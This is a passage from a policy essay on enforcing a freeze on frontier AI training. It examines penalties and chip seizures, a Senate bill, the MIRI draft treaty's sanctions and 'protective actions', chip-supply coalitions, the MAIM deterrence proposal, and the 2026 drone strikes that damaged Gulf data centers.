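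Cutting off a site's power stops a training run immediately, whereas a dispute over a fine can last years. But the company keeps its saved model and may be able to continue elsewhere. Seizing the chips prevents the company from using them again. The government normally has to pay for property it takes, but not if a court orders the owner to forfeit it because someone used it illegally. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let a state keep a car in which a man had met a prostitute, without paying his wife for her share.

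The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to declare, because the offense was too minor. A court might therefore let the government take a $14 billion cluster for a deliberate illegal training run but not for late registration.

A government can also remove much of the profit by making the model itself illegal. In 2021, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms that it had developed with customers' photos. A company might keep secret copies of a forbidden model, but it couldn't openly sell access to them. This would discourage most businesses, but it might not stop one that wanted the model for its own research or expected a superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of the law.

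Sanders's U.S. Senate bill contains no fines, prison terms or power to seize chips. The Secretary of Energy may issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The permit condition is a weak threat during the freeze, when companies can't build AI data centers anyway, but it could matter to those that want to build afterward. The bill also doesn't specify which permits this covers, and states and towns issue most of the permits a data center needs.

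The government could still use its general powers to ask a court to stop illegal construction, and a company that ignored the court's order would risk further penalties for contempt. Since a large site takes a year or more to build, court orders may be enough to enforce a construction freeze, but they would often come too late to stop a training run that takes only days.

The bill's export ban may carry stronger penalties. Existing export law punishes deliberate violations with up to 20 years in prison, but the bill borrows only definitions from that law. Congress should make clear that the penalties apply too.

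### From complaint to sanctions

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another member of cheating first notifies it. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can go to the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can call for a challenge inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until they enter, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

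If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or make the country give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions", which include sabotage and military force.

The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows ten days for a reply. But in five days, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4×10^25 operations, more than 40 times the limit for a single run. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for the council's decision, but the draft lets them skip the earlier steps in an emergency, which would include almost any serious violation at a site this large.

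When there is more time, members are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If these fail, any member with credible evidence may disrupt the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. It doesn't need the council's permission, but the action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterward.

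A country that joined the treaty would have accepted these terms, but the draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, but many international lawyers would deny that a training run is one, or that it resembles one closely enough to justify striking first.

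Sanctions have a mixed record against weapons programs. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in 2015 after years of UN sanctions. North Korea, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Even successful sanctions work slowly, so a country that already has enough chips could finish a dangerous training run long before its economy suffered. Sanctions that keep a country from getting chips are more promising.

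### Can a coalition succeed without everyone?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, argues that the treaty could work without every country joining because a few companies in a few countries control the supply of AI chips. American companies, mainly NVIDIA, design most of them, and TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory.

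Treaty members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would check what the chips were used for, and members could ban such rentals if necessary. Members could also refuse to import AI services from outsiders, so that companies outside the treaty couldn't profit by avoiding its rules. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and the poorest would get help paying for monitoring.

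Controlling access to chips can give a supplier considerable influence. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for NVIDIA chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

China is the hardest test of this strategy. The MIRI team calls China's progress in chip-making slow, but a lagging industry can still make many chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each had three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, one year's output could match the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025 in about 39 days.

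Kessler had a reason to stress the success of American export controls, and Chinese production has probably grown since then. China also had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's estimates of its legal and smuggled chips are right. An embargo could slow China down but couldn't stop it from training frontier models. The coalition therefore has to include China, as the MIRI team assumes it will.

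Even if China joined, other countries would still have chips. If three-quarters of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips are in the United States, and China has about 1.9 million, roughly 3 million are elsewhere. A country outside the treaty with 40,000 of these, a little over 1%, could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about five months if each chip were as fast as an H100.

Better algorithms could offset the chip failures that the MIRI team expects to weaken outsiders. If a fifth of a country's remaining chips failed each year, algorithms would have to improve by only 25% a year to compensate. If algorithms improved by 50% a year, the country could do two and a half times as much with its remaining chips after five years as it could with all of them at the start.

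The MIRI team thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. That seems reasonable for a country with a few hundred chips, but not for one with 40,000. The coalition would therefore have to include nearly every country with a large stock of chips from the start, which the MIRI team agrees is vital.

Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty, and even a few could help that country considerably. The draft's research ban would therefore apply to members' citizens and companies even when they work abroad. The MIRI team also proposes that the coalition pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for a country outside the treaty to hire them.

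### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States might restrain each other even without a treaty. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way to do this. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each side threatens to disable the other's project before it succeeds, whereas the nuclear doctrine relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. If China seemed close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the world, the United States might secretly corrupt the training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. China would do the same to an American project. If both governments expect this, neither has much to gain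 from racing.

The proposal includes measures to contain such a conflict. Governments would build data centers far from cities, tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centers to avoid needless attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. If they are right, some threat of sabotage will exist anyway, and MAIM would make it more predictable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, citing the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyber operations against North Korea's. It says such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing.

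A country may find it difficult to see enough of a rival's AI work to judge whether to attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, since it wouldn't require a new building. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which took far less infrastructure to develop than leading American models.

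False alarms would also add up. Suppose each side watches 20 of the other's large sites and has a 1% chance each year of wrongly judging each site to be an immediate threat. The chance that either side makes at least one such mistake within five years is 87%. The commentary also warns that the fear of being attacked could make each side want to strike first.

A ban with inspections would make such mistakes less likely. A country that expels inspectors or exceeds a training limit gives a much clearer warning than one that buys a lot of chips. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues openly include force in their treaty. They consider deterrence essential to enforcement, and think explicit conditions make it more effective and harder to abuse.

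Covert sabotage may also stop working as states get better at protecting their projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. A government can't quietly ignore a missile strike on one of its data centers the way it can ignore a failed training run.

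### The strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged several commercial data centers in the Gulf. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop AI training, but the attacks give some idea of what force could achieve.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Fortune (2026) reported that within days, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE and another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting did further damage.

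AWS divides its data centers in each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. In the UAE, drone strikes directly hit two of the three zones, while the third kept running with some disruption, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Christian (2026) writes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

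Recovery was slow. At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and 37 services there remained disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On September 15, AWS announced that it couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, though it was still working on two others in the UAE (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). By then the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

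A small number of drones therefore put large commercial sites out of action for more than six months. A government determined to finish one model might recover faster, by moving the surviving chips to another building within weeks. AWS, by contrast, could send its customers elsewhere and was repairing buildings in a region where more attacks were possible.

Most AWS customers in the UAE recovered much sooner than the buildings did. AWS says these customers restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. A developer with a saved copy of a half-trained model could resume training in the same way, if it had access to another large cluster. To end a training project, an attacker would have to destroy or block every large cluster the developer could use.

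The attacks may also make future sites harder to destroy. The UAE had planned one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. People familiar with the project told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, and that officials are considering air defenses and putting some sites underground. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete, equipment to jam drones, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The plans aren't final, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is proceeding as planned.

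Spreading out the chips would make a successful attack much harder. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among 25 sites, each could hold about 167,000 H100s. An attacker could destroy 24 of the sites and still leave one that could perform 10^25 operations in 17 hours.

Iran attacked during an existing war, so its strikes aren't evidence of whether bombing a data center in peacetime would start one.

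### Would the United States and China punish themselves?

Threats of force are most credible against countries with few chips and weak defenses. But by Lacalle's figures, 82% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The earlier draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has no veto. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could approve inspections by majority vote. Majority voting is fairer in principle, but it cannot force a nuclear power to open a military base, and the United States and China would be less likely to join a treaty under which other countries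 could outvote them.

The newer draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China run their own verification programs and giving both all the information the treaty's technical body collects. Either country could also take protective action without the council's approval. If one openly cheated, the other would have to decide whether to negotiate, leave the treaty or attack a nuclear power. Enforcement between the two would then look much like MAIM, though with better information.

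Whether the two governments would comply depends largely on what their leaders believe about the danger. If both think that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, neither gains anything by building one secretly, and each mainly needs evidence that the other isn't trying. If one decides that it can control a superintelligence, it has a strong reason to cheat. A government could also change its mind after the treaty took effect, for instance because of an election or an apparent advance in AI safety.

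Some company leaders say they would stop or slow down if others did. The findings in Sanders's bill quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused. According to the same findings, Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Their support would make a treaty easier to pass, but they haven't agreed to let foreign inspectors into their data centers or to accept punishment for violations.

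The two governments would also have different interests in enforcing the ban. The United States would give up a lead, so American officials would face strong pressure from companies, investors and the military to overlook violations at home. China would gain from a freeze that stopped its rival from moving further ahead, so it would want strict enforcement against American companies. It might be much less strict with its own. When China banned cryptocurrency mining, some local officials protected the mines.

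American policy in 2026 still aimed to compete with China. The government first eased sales of some advanced chips to China, then tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries. Neither decision required the United States to limit its own training, which a government preparing for joint inspections would have to start doing.

The two countries could also clash over enforcement in other countries. The first part of the UAE campus is a project with OpenAI, Oracle and NVIDIA. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened to attack it and published a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. If China fired missiles at the campus to stop a forbidden training run, it could kill some of those troops, even if the treaty allowed the strike. The United States would have safer options, such as ordering the American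 companies to stop the run and withholding new chips, but China would have to trust it to use them.
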